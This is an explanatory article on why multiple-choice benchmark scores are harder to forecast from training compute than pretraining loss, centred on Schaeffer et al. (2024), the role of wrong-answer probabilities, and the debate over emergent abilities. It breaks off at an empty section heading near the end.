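# Why benchmark scores are harder to predict from scale than training loss: the argument of Schaeffer et al. (2024)

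## How a multiple-choice score is computed from a model's probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. Its *pretraining loss* measures how well it predicts, and falls as the predictions improve. To test what a model can do, researchers mostly use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers on subjects such as law, physics or common sense. The loss is easy to forecast. Researchers train some small models, fit a curve (a *scaling law*) to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a model trained with much more compute, but scores on single benchmarks often follow no such curve.

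Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how scores on 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study changed as pretraining loss improved. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, the scores fell, scattered, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The 39% depends on that study's set-up as much as on the tasks, since Lourie, Hu and Cho also found a benchmark that looked erratic in one group's experiments and clean in another's. But the mixture is not peculiar to one data set, since Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, also describe tasks that improve steadily, tasks that level off and tasks that get worse with scale.

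In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (posted in June 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025), Schaeffer et al. partly explain why benchmark scores are harder to predict from scale than training loss. They acknowledge that many factors contribute, but focus on one. A multiple-choice score depends on how the model's probability for the right answer compares with its probabilities for a few specific wrong answers, so forecasting the score also requires forecasting the wrong answers' probabilities.

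The link between loss and ability has also entered policy debate. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another unit, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

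### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and note how probable it makes "chocolate" as the fourth. Do the same for each token of the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

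$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the tokens of a text that the model did not see in training. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.05, that token adds $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$ to the sum; at 0.10 it would add 2.30. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. A loss of 2.30 therefore gives a perplexity of about 10, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

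This formula uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss at that position would be 3.00 whether the other 0.95 was almost entirely on "coffee" or spread over thousands of tokens. The difference matters when "coffee" is one of the options in a multiple-choice question.

The usual horizontal axis of a scaling law is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard estimate. To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

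$$C \approx 6ND$$

for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.050, when model size and the other training choices suit the budget. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$, an 11% reduction, and the next factor of ten takes off another 11%. Some of their trends ran over more than seven orders of magnitude. Later versions of the law add a floor, a loss that no amount of compute will get below:

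$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Subtracting the floor $E$ and taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, which makes extrapolation tempting. But the line is an empirical regularity, and a textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), warns that its slope can differ between experimental regimes. The regularity also takes work to find. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training configurations (such as learning rates) they tried at each size. They saw no law with four configurations per size and got an accurate one only with 256. So the loss is predictable for carefully trained models. This is a weaker claim than people sometimes make, but the loss is still far more predictable than a typical benchmark score.

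### From log likelihood to accuracy

A multiple-choice *item* consists of a question, one right answer and some wrong ones. The obvious way to test a model would be to let it write a reply and mark it. The benchmarks at issue here work differently. The evaluator appends each offered answer to the question in turn and reads off how probable the model finds that text. For a question $x$ and an answer $a_i$ made up of the tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2, \dots$, the *log likelihood* of the answer is

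$$\ell_i = \sum_{j} \ln p(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

where $a_i^{<j}$ stands for the answer's tokens before the $j$-th. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) gives this formula and notes a common variant, in which the prompt lists the options under the letters A to D and the "answer" is just the letter. The arithmetic that follows is the same for both.

For the right answer, $\ell$ is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to a few tokens. Pretraining loss uses the same kind of logarithms, but with the sign flipped and averaged over much more text. If loss on general text improves smoothly with compute, it is reasonable to hope that $\ell$ will too. In a short summary of the work, Schaeffer and colleagues describe three steps for getting from log likelihoods to accuracy. The log likelihoods are converted to probabilities, the probabilities are rescaled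 over the available choices, and a threshold is applied.

**Exponentiating.** The *vocabulary probability* of an answer is

$$v_i = e^{\ell_i}$$

The raw probability of an answer choice is its probability out of everything the model could write at that point. It tends to be small because there are many other things the model could write. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) discusses the case of a model that splits its probability between "bath" and "bathtub" when only one of them is an answer choice.

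For a single item, this step loses no information, since taking the logarithm reverses it. A higher log likelihood always means a higher vocabulary probability, though a straight line in $\ell$ becomes a curve in $v$. When averaged over several items, however, the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.10 and 0.10 to the right answers on two items, and another assigns 0.50 and 0.01. The second model has the higher average probability (0.255 against 0.10) but the lower average log likelihood (−2.65 against −2.30).

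**Rescaling.** The *choice probability* of an answer is its share of the probability that falls on the $K$ offered answers:

$$c_i = \frac{v_i}{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_K}$$

This is where the wrong answers come in. Write $v_*$ and $c_*$ for the right answer's vocabulary and choice probability, and $W$ for the total vocabulary probability of the wrong answers. A little rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{c_*}{1-c_*} = \ln v_* - \ln W$$

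The first term on the right is the log likelihood of the correct answer. Forecasting it perfectly still leaves $\ln W$ unknown, and $W$ can grow faster than $v_*$. The rescaling also discards the absolute size of the probabilities, so a model that gives the four options 0.010, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003 has the same choice probabilities as one that gives each option ten times as much.

**Scoring.** The *Brier score*, a measure borrowed from weather forecasting, is the squared distance between the choice probabilities and the ideal of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others:

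$$B = (1-c_*)^2 + \sum_{i \neq *} c_i^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (all the probability on one wrong answer), so lower is better. *Accuracy* on an item is 1 if the right answer has the highest choice probability and 0 otherwise, and a benchmark's accuracy is the average over its items. Both metrics are computed directly from the choice probabilities. The Brier score uses the size of every probability, while accuracy depends only on which choice has the highest, so a right answer counts the same whether its lead is small or large.

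Evaluators often adjust log likelihoods for length before comparing the answers. Every extra token adds a negative number to $\ell$, so raw log likelihoods tend to favour short answers, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out. One adjustment is to divide each log likelihood by the answer's length in bytes. For example, if a right answer of 20 bytes has a log likelihood of −6 and a wrong answer of 5 bytes has one of −4, the wrong answer scores higher on the raw numbers, but the right answer scores higher per byte (−0.30 against −0.80). The adjustment can therefore change a benchmark score without any change in the model, but the score still depends on the log likelihoods of the wrong answers.

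The names of these quantities can be misleading. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for instance, uses "average probability of correct choice" for a length-adjusted probability of the right answer's text given the question. This quantity doesn't depend on the wrong answers, so it is closer to a vocabulary probability than to a choice probability.

### One item, two models

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The numbers below are invented.

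| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary probability of Canberra | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Vocabulary probabilities of Sydney, Melbourne, Perth | 0.004, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.025, 0.003, 0.002 |
| Log likelihood of Canberra | −4.61 | −3.91 |
| Choice probability of Canberra | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Choice probabilities of Sydney, Melbourne, Perth | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.335 | 0.615 |
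| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is better by the measure closest to pretraining loss because it gives the right answer, Canberra, twice the probability. But the total probability on the three wrong cities tripled, from 0.010 to 0.030. Canberra's choice probability therefore fell from 0.010/0.020 to 0.020/0.050, the Brier score got worse, and a correct item became an incorrect one. The larger model may have learned both that the name of an Australian city belongs here, which would raise Canberra's probability, and that people often write "Sydney", which would raise Sydney's more.

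The total probability on the four offered answers rose from 0.020 to 0.050, so the larger model was more likely to answer in the expected form, but its score did not improve. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this possibility in their title, "Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy".

Accuracy can drop from 1 to 0 without an abrupt change inside the model. Sydney's probability could rise gradually past Canberra's over many intermediate sizes, and the drop would still happen all at once where the two cross. Such jumps in score matter to the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in large models. The example shows only that the reversal is possible. Measurements are needed to find out how often wrong answers disturb the trend in real models.

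### How much the choice probability settles

An exact forecast of the right answer's choice probability $c_*$ is sometimes enough to determine whether the model gets an item right. If $c_*$ is above 1/2, the item is right, because the wrong answers together hold less than 1/2 and none of them can match it. If $c_*$ is below $1/K$, the item is wrong, because $K$ numbers that sum to one cannot all be below $1/K$, so some wrong answer has a higher probability.

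If the correct answer's choice probability is between $1/K$ and 1/2, where $K$ is the number of options, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers. The larger model gave Canberra 0.40 but was marked wrong because it gave Sydney 0.50. If it had given each of the three wrong cities 0.20, it would have been marked right with the same 0.40 on Canberra. The range from $1/K$ to 1/2 is 0.25 to 0.50 with four options and 0.10 to 0.50 with ten. With two options, $1/K$ is 1/2, so the choice probability alone determines the score, except in a tie.

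The Brier score depends less than accuracy does on how the remaining probability, $1-c_*$, is divided among the wrong answers. The sum of the wrong answers' squared probabilities is smallest when they are all equal and largest when one wrong answer has all of the remaining probability, so the score lies between $\frac{K}{K-1}(1-c_*)^2$ and $2(1-c_*)^2$. For four options and $c_* = 0.40$, the Brier score can range from 0.48 to 0.72, while accuracy can be either 0 or 1.

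A forecast of the log likelihood alone is even less informative about whether the model will get an item right. Under raw scoring, if no option is the beginning of another, the item is certainly right when the correct answer's vocabulary probability is above 1/2, which is a log likelihood above −0.69. At lower values, a single wrong answer may or may not have a higher probability, so there is no level below which the item is certainly wrong. The two models in the example were below the threshold, at −4.61 and −3.91.

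## The evidence that wrong answers weaken the link between score and compute

The Canberra example used invented numbers, but Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. They ran five families of openly available language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and checked, for every item, how closely each kind of score followed training compute.

### The experiment

The models in a series should differ in compute and in as little else as possible. Schaeffer and colleagues used two kinds of series. One kind consists of models of several sizes that one developer trained in the same way. The other consists of *checkpoints* of a single model, which are copies its developer saved partway through training. A later checkpoint has seen more tokens, so it has used more compute.

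| Series | What varies | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, by size | 14 million to 12 billion parameters | 9 |
| Pythia-12B | 2 million to 300 billion training tokens | 8 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111 million to 13 billion parameters, with tokens in proportion | 7 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 billion to 2.4 trillion training tokens | 7 |
| INCITE-7B | 240 billion to 1 trillion training tokens | 6 |
| LLM360 Amber (7B) | 0 to 1.26 trillion training tokens | 13 |

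No model has more than 13 billion parameters, and four of the six series follow a single model through its training. Compute grows about 150,000-fold over the Pythia-12B checkpoints but only about fourfold over the INCITE-7B checkpoints, where a trend would be hard to see. INCITE was a slight outlier, but Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this was because benchmark questions had leaked into its training data.

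For each item, Schaeffer et al. computed a *score-compute correlation*, which is 1 if the score rises in step with compute over the series, −1 if it falls in step as compute rises, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. They used three standard measures. Pearson's measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks instead of values, so only the order of the models matters. Kendall's compares the models two at a time and counts how often the one with more compute also has the higher score.

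The paper's main illustration is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log likelihood as the score, about 90% of the items had a correlation with compute above 0.75 in every model family examined. (This threshold allows for some disorder. If eight models are in perfect order except that the first and fourth are swapped, Spearman's correlation is 0.79.) Exponentiating to get vocabulary probabilities doesn't change the ranks, so the Spearman and Kendall correlations stay the same. Rescaling those probabilities over the offered choices cut the share of items above 0.75 to about 40%. The Brier score correlated with compute about as strongly as these choice probabilities did, and accuracy correlated less strongly than either.

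The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues summarised each distribution of correlations in four ways and counted how often the metrics fell in the expected order: log likelihood, vocabulary probability, choice probability, Brier score, accuracy. The order held in at least 82.4% of cases with Pearson's measure, 85.6% with Spearman's and 90.4% with Kendall's. They counted only strict inequalities, presumably the drops in correlation at choice probability and at accuracy, since exponentiating the log likelihood doesn't change the ranks.

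Three of the four summaries largely reflect the mean. The four are the mean, the median, the area under the curve that gives the share of items above each threshold, and a distance from the ideal in which every correlation is 1 (or every one is −1). The area equals the mean plus one, and the distance, in its usual form, equals one minus the mean whenever the mean is positive. This overlap, which the paper does not mention, makes the percentages less impressive but does not affect the drop from 90% to 40%.

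To get from these numbers to an explanation of unpredictable benchmarks takes four premises:

1. Item by item, the log likelihood of the right answer follows compute closely.
2. The scores computed from it follow compute less closely.
3. The probabilities of the wrong answers cause the loss.
4. The disturbance does not average out over the items of a benchmark.

### Following compute is not the same as being forecastable

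The 90% figure supports the claim about log likelihood, but a rank correlation measures only a weak kind of predictability. Suppose an item's log likelihood rises slightly with each model, from −9.0 to −8.4 over seven models, then jumps to −2.0 at the eighth. Spearman's correlation is 1, but nobody who had seen only the first seven values would have forecast the eighth. Conversely, a score that stays nearly constant, with only small random variation, has a correlation near 0 but is very easy to forecast.

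The direct test would be a *backtest*, in which the forecaster fits a trend only to models trained with less compute and checks it against an existing model trained with more. Schaeffer and colleagues say they did not do this. Their correlations use every model in a series at once.

The probability of a short piece of text may also change less predictably than an average over many tokens. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed individual tokens through the training of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Average perplexity fell smoothly, but a significant number of tokens became less probable as training went on, and in larger models some of these later recovered. Since a benchmark answer is often only a few tokens long, some items probably don't follow the average.

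### A right-or-wrong score cannot correlate perfectly

Part of the fall at accuracy is an artefact of the measure. Accuracy on one item is 0 or 1, and a score with two values cannot line up perfectly with eight different amounts of compute. Take the most orderly item possible, which the models get wrong up to some point and right ever after. If the last $k$ of $n$ models get it right, Spearman's correlation is

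$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}}$$

The paper does not give this formula or the values below, which follow from it. With eight checkpoints, a clean switch from wrong to right halfway through gives a correlation of 0.87. If only the last two checkpoints get the item right, the correlation is 0.76, and if only the last one does, it is 0.58. An item that switches at the last checkpoint therefore falls below 0.75 even though its scores are perfectly ordered. Adding checkpoints doesn't help much, because the correlation for a halfway switch stays near 0.87. The correlation is undefined for an item that every checkpoint gets right, because its score never varies.

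We can't easily tell how much of accuracy's shortfall comes from this ceiling without comparing each item's correlation with the highest it could reach. But the ceiling doesn't affect the earlier and larger drop. Choice probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so it could have correlated perfectly with compute, but on most ARC Challenge items it didn't.

The ceiling also mostly disappears once accuracy is averaged over many items. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values, and scored 21 checkpoints of each. They used Kendall's measure to assess how steadily whole-benchmark scores moved with training. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items on how a described scene continues, accuracy and a continuous probability score both reached 0.99. On ARC Challenge,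 accuracy reached 0.88 and the continuous score 0.91. The gap was wide on COPA, which has only 100 items, with accuracy at 0.56 and the continuous score at 0.90.

### Two trends that partly cancel

Rescaling over the choices makes the *log odds* of the right answer, $\ln\frac{c_*}{1-c_*}$, equal to $\ln v_* - \ln W$, where $v_*$ is the right answer's vocabulary probability and $W$ is the wrong answers' total. The log odds rise exactly when the choice probability $c_*$ rises, so both have the same rank correlation with compute. Since $c_*$ depends only on $v_*$ and $W$, if $v_*$ follows compute on an item and $c_*$ does not, the difference must come from $W$. This much follows from the definition of $c_*$, but how $W$ weakens the correlation has to be learned from data.

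Xia and colleagues checked the options of 74 multiple-choice tasks and found that right and wrong ones alike became more probable as OPT models grew. They had expected larger models to give wrong options less probability, because these are mostly false statements. On tasks where accuracy improved gradually, the probabilities of right and wrong options began to diverge only late, and accuracy rose because of this divergence rather than because wrong options lost probability. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect choices tend to rise together with compute. The OPT results extend this pattern to a model thirteen times the size of any that Schaeffer and colleagues used, but they are averages over tasks, so they don't show what happens on single items.

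If both terms rise, subtracting one from the other removes much of the trend and leaves the noise. In an invented example, not taken from the paper, eight models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute. For each tenfold increase in compute, $\ln v_*$ rises by 0.50 and $\ln W$ by 0.40, and each has independent random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.20. The log likelihood then has a Pearson correlation with log compute of about 0.96. The log odds rise by only 0.10 per tenfold increase, with a scatter of 0.28, so their correlation is about 0.42, even though both terms follow log compute closely.

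The scatter need not be independent, though. If a checkpoint happens to give more probability to the general form of the answers, right and wrong answers will both become more probable, and subtraction will remove that shared scatter along with the trend. In the invented case, the two scatters would have to correlate at 0.98 for the log odds to follow compute as well as the log likelihood does. Such a high correlation seems unlikely, but only measurement can rule it out. Schaeffer and colleagues report that, at any given probability of the right answer, the probability on wrong answers varies by several orders of magnitude. This is weaker evidence than the within-item correlations, because the spread runs across the different items of a benchmark. An item with long, strange wrong answers will have a tiny $W$ in every model, and a constant $W$ doesn't weaken the trend.

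Some of the apparent loss of predictability may be steady decline, which these measures don't distinguish from noise. If the wrong answers on an item steadily gain probability faster than the right one as compute grows, the item's choice probability falls steadily and its correlation with compute is close to −1. Its score is then easy to predict, but it still counts among the 60% of items whose correlation doesn't exceed 0.75. The distance measure has the same problem, because a benchmark with half its items at 1 and half at −1 gets the same value as one with every item at 0.

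*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support, though it had a different purpose. It trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 mixtures of data and tested whether small models could predict which of two mixtures would give the higher accuracy at the largest size. On five of ten benchmarks, the plain probability of the right answer and the total probability on all the answers both predicted the winner better at small scale than accuracy did. Choice probability and the margin over the most likely wrong answer did no better than accuracy, even though they are also continuous. This difference fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account, because the two scores without an advantage are the ones that penalise probability on wrong answers.

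Near the full size, the order tended to reverse, and accuracy, margin and choice probability became the better predictors. That makes sense if the result being predicted depends on the wrong answers and small models cannot yet show how much probability a larger model will give them. However, Magnusson and colleagues compared training data rather than amounts of compute, so their result supports the mechanism only indirectly.

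### Whether the fluctuations average out

This evidence concerns single items, but people mostly want to forecast the score on a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues say that fluctuations in the probability of wrong answers do not "average out" across items, because accuracy and the Brier score are nonlinear. If probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to beating the right answer.

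This claim is too strong in general. Nonlinearity means that fluctuations can change the average score, but the score can still be steady. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the right answer leads by one standard deviation of the noise on every item. The noise then lowers accuracy from 100% to about 84%. But if it is independent from item to item, the score on a 1,000-item benchmark has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points.

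The worst case for independent flips is a set of items that are each a coin toss. On 1,000 of them the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000}$, or about 1.6 points, and it shrinks as items are added. A shift that many items share is another matter. Say the right answer's lead over its best rival, in log likelihood, is spread over the items in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If one model has all its leads lower by 0.2, it loses about 4 points of accuracy, and it loses the same 4 points whether the benchmark has 1,000 items or 14,000. (These calculations, too, are absent from the paper.)

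The ten models of Madaan and colleagues differ only in their random starting values, so they allow a rough test of how much of the fluctuation items share. The last column below shows the paper's 95% confidence intervals divided by 1.96. For a given accuracy, that is the most the score could typically vary if items flipped independently.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between models (points) | Upper limit for independent flips (points) |
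|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, full answers | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, answer letters | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On most of these benchmarks, the models differ by less than the limit for independent flips, as expected if most items are settled and a minority flip on their own. The exception is MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, when the model has to choose a letter from A to D. The spread there is 50% larger than the limit, so many items must be flipping together. These models scored about 26% in that format, barely above guessing. A likely cause of the large spread is a preference for one letter, which would raise or lower the score on every question whose correct answer is that letter.

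*Signal and Noise* (2025) measured the noise from random starting values, from the order of the training data, and from one checkpoint to the next. It found that benchmarks noisy in one respect were noisy in the others. Checkpoint noise was low for HellaSwag and high for ARC Challenge, as we would expect because HellaSwag averages over nine times as many items. Magnusson and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs that differed in starting values and data order. But they had only three runs per data mixture, which makes each estimate imprecise, so the largest of their many estimates is bound to be too high.

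None of these experiments varies the scale of the model, though a shared shift is most plausible as models grow. Larger models might give more probability to a common web misconception across hundreds of questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example. It grouped questions by difficulty, and in all three data sets shown, accuracy on the hardest group fell with scale and then stayed near zero, well below guessing. The paper's explanation is that these questions have distracting wrong answers. Difficulty was measured by how badly the same models did, which guarantees a low score for the hardest group but does not explain the initial fall.

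The averaging premise therefore holds for shifts shared across items but not for independent ones. A benchmark's average score is sometimes smooth even when its individual items are noisy. For example, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast whole-benchmark accuracy with an average error of about two points.

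### A trend for every wrong answer

Schaeffer and colleagues end by suggesting that it might be possible to fit a scaling trend to each wrong answer of each item, since wrong answers tend to gain probability along with right ones. A forecaster would extend all the trends to a larger amount of compute and check which answer has the highest probability, to predict when the model will switch from a wrong answer to the right one. The trends have to be fitted item by item because the average probability of wrong answers across a benchmark is a poor guide to the probability of any particular wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

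A switch is hard to predict because it happens where two nearly parallel lines cross. Suppose the right answer trails a wrong one by 0.2 in log likelihood and gains 0.10 on it with every tenfold increase in compute. The lines then cross after a hundredfold increase. If the forecaster misjudges the gap by 0.1, the true crossing could come after a tenfold or a thousandfold increase. A benchmark of 1,000 four-option items would require fitting 4,000 such lines, and most of the series in the experiment had fewer than ten points per line. If errors on separate items were independent, they would partly cancel in the benchmark's average.

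The nearest published attempt is *Item Response Scaling Laws*, which has Schaeffer and Koyejo among its authors. It borrows from the theory of human testing, where each test taker has an ability and each question a difficulty. The model's ability $\theta$ rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the predicted probability of the right answer to question $j$ is

$$\sigma\big(d_j(\theta - z_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

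where $z_j$ is the question's difficulty and $d_j$ controls how sharply the curve rises. All models share the question parameters, which makes the fit much cheaper than a separate curve for every model and question. Truong, Tu, Schaeffer and Koyejo calibrated it on the checkpoints from *DataDecide*, with 37,682 questions. But it has one curve per question, for the right answer, and none for the wrong ones. Even so, on three of the ten benchmarks, HellaSwag among them, it found no trend that could predict which data mixture would win.

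Test theory already has a tool for the missing part. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the nominal response model, which Bock published in 1972 and which gives each answer option its own parameters. In its standard form the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$c_i = \frac{e^{\alpha_i + \beta_i\theta}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j + \beta_j\theta}}$$

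If $\theta$ is linear in log compute, this model fits a straight line to the log likelihood of every answer, then rescales over the choices. This is Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal in different notation, with the advantage that any fluctuation common to all the answers cancels. *Item Response Scaling Laws* lists models of this general kind as future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a backtest of separate compute trends for the wrong answers.

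## How the finding bears on the debate over emergent abilities

On some benchmarks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, when scores start to climb steeply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody can therefore predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

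Their examples come from several developers. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about $10^{23}$. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to $5 \times 10^{23}$ did much better. The most telling case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

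### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that the word "emergent" combines two properties. *Sharpness* means that the score jumps from one model size to the next. *Unpredictability* means that no one could tell from the smaller models where the change would come. A score can have either property without the other.

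On a question with two options, three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, might have log odds of −1.6, −1.1 and −0.6 for the right answer. Accuracy is 0 for all three. If the trend continues, the log odds will pass zero after a further sixteenfold increase in compute, and accuracy will jump from 0 to 1. This jump is abrupt, but it can be predicted from the log odds.

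Consider another two-option question and five models, again ten times apart. The right answer's log likelihood rises by 0.5 at every step. The wrong answer's stays flat for the first three models and then rises by 0.8 per step, perhaps because the larger models have learned a common misconception. If the right answer's log likelihood starts 0.2 higher, the Brier scores are 0.41, 0.22, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.25. None of these changes is abrupt, but a forecaster who extended the trend in the first three models' log odds would have expected the fifth to score 0.02. Real benchmarks can also scale irregularly without a jump. Of the five irregular patterns that Lourie and colleagues distinguish, only "breakthrough" scaling includes a jump.

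The first example shows a gap in the 2022 definition, because an ability that is unpredictable from smaller models' accuracy may be predictable from something else about them. Wei and colleagues had looked for such a signal. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved while the scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

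### The case for a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a five-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of an exact match is $p^5$.

| Probability of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match | Expected number of wrong tokens |
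|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, but almost all of the rise in exact match comes in the last two. (Errors on neighbouring tokens aren't really independent, as the paper acknowledges.)

Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. A model with a per-token probability of 0.3 would get about 24 answers right out of 10,000. On a test of 100 questions, it would have a 78% chance of getting none right, in which case it would seem unable to do the task.

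To test this account, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match, accuracy showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, and the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, every model beat chance even on exact match. The experiment covered only four model sizes, but both curves came from the same outputs, so the difference between them must come from the scoring.

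The researchers also went through BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had compiled. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many of the tasks use those two metrics. In a third, more direct experiment, small image networks reconstructed pictures with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct pictures suddenly.

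For multiple-choice tasks, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" proposed using the Brier score instead of accuracy. On tasks where the LaMDA models' accuracy had jumped, their Brier scores improved smoothly. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper concludes more cautiously that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

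### Why a smooth score can still be hard to forecast

The 2023 paper describes performance under continuous metrics as "smooth, continuous, predictable", but smoothness and continuity don't guarantee predictability. Its experiments plotted the scores of existing models and did not test whether the scores of larger models could be predicted from those of smaller ones. They therefore provide good evidence about how sharply scores rise, but little about whether the rise can be predicted. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected that the abilities are still unpredictable if nobody can tell in advance which metrics will show a jump, or when.

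All three authors from the earlier paper also worked on Schaeffer et al. (2024), which corrects the claim for multiple-choice benchmarks. On individual questions, the Brier score correlated with compute no better than choice probability did. In the misconception example, a continuous metric prevents a jump in the score when one answer overtakes another, but a forecaster still has to know how the probability of the wrong answer will change with scale.

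The two sets of results are compatible. The smooth LaMDA curves are averages over whole tasks, whereas the later correlations are for single items, and some of the noise in single items averages out.

Exact-match scores can't always be predicted from the probability of the right answer alone, because the probabilities of wrong answers can matter too. If a model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, its chance of an exact match is the vocabulary probability of the right answer, including the token that ends it. A forecast of that answer's log likelihood is then enough to predict the score. But evaluators often have the model write its most probable token every time, so it gets a digit right only if no other digit has a higher probability. Competition from wrong answers can therefore make scores on written answers harder to predict, as it does for multiple-choice scores,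 although Schaeffer and colleagues studied only multiple choice.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

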